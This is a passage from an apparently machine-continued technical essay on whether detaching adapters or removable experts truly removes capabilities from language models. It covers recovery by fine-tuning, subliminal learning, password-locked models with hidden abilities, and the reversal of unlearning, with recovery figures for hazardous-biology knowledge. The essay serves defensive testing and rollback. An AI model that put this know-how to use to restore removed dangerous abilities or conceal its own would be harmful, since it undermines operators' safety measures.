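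The result depends on keeping the content out of the base. In another experiment, half of the training text had no topic labels, and the base learned from all of it. With the adapters off, the model still scored 0.85 on the supposedly removed fields. An operator could therefore detach a virology adapter without realising that the base had learned much of the same virology.

### Adapters merged into the base or trained with it

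An operator who merges an adapter into the base model and keeps only the merged file can no longer detach the adapter. Deleting the separate adapter file doesn't remove the ability, which is now part of the merged weights. Reloading an untouched copy of the base makes the ability as hard to recover as it was before fine-tuning, while subtracting the adapter does so only approximately because of rounding.

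If the base weights also train while the adapter is attached, they may learn part of the task themselves. Removing the adapter then leaves that part in place, and recovery may take less training than it would have from the original base. The earlier argument doesn't apply here because θ has changed.

Experiments without adapters show that weights can keep traces of earlier training that barely show in a model's ordinary behaviour. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models that had learned one language and then trained fully on another relearned the first faster than comparison models. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) found a similar advantage for facts that a language model had partly forgotten. Some of that advantage could come from what the model still remembered, but the estimate stayed positive after the researchers adjusted for this.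 Training an adapter can't give a frozen base such an advantage, because it leaves the base's weights unchanged.

Training the base and the removable part together doesn't always spread the ability into the base. When half the labels were missing, Roland and colleagues' removable modules kept more of the content out of the rest of the network than LoRA adapters did. The model scored 0.60 on the removed fields with the modules off, compared with 0.85 with the LoRA adapters detached.

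Knowledge that a pretrained model already has is harder to separate. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports tests of REX, a method intended to move hazardous knowledge into extra experts and then remove them. The table shows percent accuracy on a four-option test of hazardous biology, where guessing would score 25%. The fine-tuning in the last two rows used 250 million tokens of general instruction data without the life-science portions.

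| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Extra experts removed | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Extra experts removed, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The cleaned model after fine-tuning | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| The cleaned model, fine-tuned with the experts back in place and then without them | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Removing the experts alone left most of the knowledge in place, although it lowered the score more than removing the same number of ordinary experts, which hardly changed it. RMU then lowered accuracy to near chance, but ordinary fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge. Fine-tuning restored less when the removable experts were present during it. The researchers attribute this to the router, which kept sending biology-related text to those experts, so more of the relearning happened in weights that were later removed.

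A removable part can therefore protect the rest of the model during later training, but an operator can't assume that it will. They can find out what remains only by running a recovery test on the weights left after removal.

### Adapters whose outputs trained the base

An operator may also train the next version of the base on answers that the adapted model gave to users. Detaching the adapter then removes only the adapter's own weights. The new base keeps whatever it learned from the answers and may show the ability without further training. To undo that, the operator needs a copy of the base from before it was trained on those answers.

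If the answers contain worked solutions or new facts, this is ordinary distillation. Removing the answers that obviously relate to the adapter's task may not be enough, because a model can pick up a trait from unrelated text, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows a typical experiment, in which researchers instruct a model to love cats, have it generate sequences of numbers, filter out any visible reference to cats, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the starting model on 10,000 of the outputs. The copy may then name cats as its favourite animal more often.

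According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect also occurs when the first model got its trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. It is most consistent when both models derive from the same model, as a base and its adapted version always do. Checking the new base only for the adapter's own trait could miss some of the effect. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which tested 30 colour preferences, training a student on outputs from a model that favoured one colour sometimes raised the student's preference for another colour more than its preference for the favoured one.

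It is unclear how much of this applies to an ordinary deployment. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to training the student with LoRA, and reports that students pick up the trait only sometimes. If that explanation is right, a base updated by full fine-tuning should be at less risk. These experiments also concern preferences, and passing on a liking for cats takes much less information than passing on the ability to solve a hard problem.

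### What makes recovery cheaper afterwards

Detaching the adapter leaves C(T_δ | θ) unchanged, but the people involved may now have more than θ. If they also have the adapter φ, the relevant quantity is C(T_δ | θ, φ), which is little more than the length of the code that loads the adapter.

Some systems rely on being able to reload adapters. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes an AI agent that first tries each task with its unchanged base model. If it fails, it looks for an adapter from a similar earlier task and loads it for a second attempt. The base model's own weights contain none of the lessons from earlier tasks, but the system can recover any of them by loading its adapter. Similarly, putting REX's removed experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its hazardous-biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

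Deleting the adapter file may not delete every copy of the update. A system in *MLUBench* (2026) merges adapters into a copy of the base model and caches the merged models to save time. An operator who withdrew an adapter from a system like this would also have to clear the cache.

A saved adapter can also reduce the training needed for related abilities. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) compared two adapters on the same frozen base, one starting from scratch and one that had already learned a symbolic version of the task. Both trained on the same mix of data, which included versions of the task in words. At the last comparison, the adapter with earlier training was 18.6 percentage points ahead. Since both used the same base, all of that lead came from the saved adapter.

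A damaged adapter may be worth keeping as well. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) examined mathematical reasoning adapters that further training had broken. In one test, five updates on 160 examples recovered at least half of the lost accuracy. The base model had written the correct solutions used as examples, so it probably still had much of the ability, and a new adapter might have learned almost as quickly.

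Logged answers can substitute for the adapter file. If the adapter brought out an ability, a few logged answers may be enough to train a replacement. They also show the ability at full strength, which avoids the problem Greenblatt and colleagues had when they tried to unlock strong models with a weaker model's answers. If the adapter stored facts, training on the logs can restore only those that came up in conversation.

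Knowing the recipe for an adapter saves the cost of searching for one. Wang and colleagues spent about $526 on all their experiments for *Tina*. Training and testing every saved version from their most successful run cost $31, while reproducing the best version costs $9 because its settings and stopping point are now known. The $526 overstates the cost of searching for this one adapter because it also paid for other adapters and comparisons. However, Wang and colleagues avoided an expensive search by starting from settings that other groups had published.

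Even without the recipe, it helps to know the ability exists. Suppose one of twenty possible training setups would bring it out. A tester who tries five at random will miss the right one 75% of the time, and may conclude that the base lacks the ability. Someone who has seen the adapter work has reason to try the other fifteen.

### What this means for testing and rollback

A test with the adapter off measures what the base model does by default, which may be much less than what it can do after a little training. In the invented database example, the base would score 5% on such a test, but training it on a hundred examples raises its score to 76%. *Bits That Count* draws the same distinction for dangerous abilities, because a model that has a dangerous ability but hasn't received the right prompt poses a different risk from a model that lacks the ability.

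A model's default score can badly understate its abilities, as it did for the password-locked models that Le and colleagues tested. A single recovery method may also miss them. Adding random noise to a model's weights sometimes disrupts hidden behaviour, but when Niyigaba and colleagues tried it on two password-locked models, accuracy rose to only about 16%, far below the accuracy reached with five solved examples in the prompt. Researchers had deliberately hidden the abilities in these models, so the gap between default score and ability may be smaller in an ordinary base model.

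An operator who withdraws an adapter because it gave a model a dangerous ability should therefore assume that the base model still has the ability until a recovery test with a suitable control suggests otherwise. Someone with the original data and computation can reach the dangerous score from those base weights, because that is how the adapter was trained. If the adapter supplied most of the dangerous content, the base model should need about as much data as the control to reach that score.

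If an operator withdraws one of many adapters served from the same base model, the others still run on weights that may hold the ability, so the same caution applies to them. The withdrawn adapter, any merged copies and the logged answers also need as much protection as the ability itself. Keeping one secure copy of the adapter would let testers check later whether a safety measure had stopped the adapter from working.

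### What each response changes

Restricting access leaves the weights and the task complexity unchanged, but limits who can use the weights. If an operator keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders can't train a replacement adapter. They can still write prompts and sample many answers, which may be enough to elicit the capability when the base model already succeeds fairly often. Once the weights are public, the operator can't take back the copies.

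Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could release a base model publicly and give specialised modules only to trusted users. Withholding the modules offers little protection if the base model has already learned the same material.

A developer could also try to make the base model resistant to fine-tuning. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a pretraining method that uses a hidden mask over the weights. Earlier methods were mostly meant to block particular tasks, so the developer had to know in advance what to block, whereas this one is meant to make fine-tuning harder in general. The paper's analysis assumes the attacker doesn't know the mask. Resistance to fine-tuning also wouldn't stop someone from bringing out an ability with a prompt.

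Unlearning changes the weights to try to make a capability harder to recover. In the REX study's comparison, RMU lowered Qwen3.5's hazardous-biology score from 83.2% to 44.1%, but fine-tuning on the general instruction data raised it to 78.3%. The recovery was smaller for computer security, where RMU lowered the score from 57.6% to 27.5% and the same fine-tuning raised it to 40.6%. The old adapter might still work after unlearning, so an operator should test it on the new weights as well as train new ones.

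If the operator replaces the base with a model whose training data contained none of the dangerous material, recovering the capability should take about as much effort as teaching it to any similar model. Roland and colleagues found that filtering became more effective as their models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights. But filtering the data this way requires another pretraining run and a good way to identify the material. Shilov and colleagues point to a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it would remove more than 8% of the training data. A user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

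Filtering is much harder to apply to a general ability. A developer can leave out papers on virology, but multi-step reasoning draws on mathematics, code and ordinary explanations throughout the training data. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that an unwanted ability may be impossible to separate cleanly from useful ones when they overlap heavily. If an adapter becomes dangerous because it makes the base model reason better, replacing the base could remove much of what makes the model useful. The operator may then have to rely mainly on restricting access.
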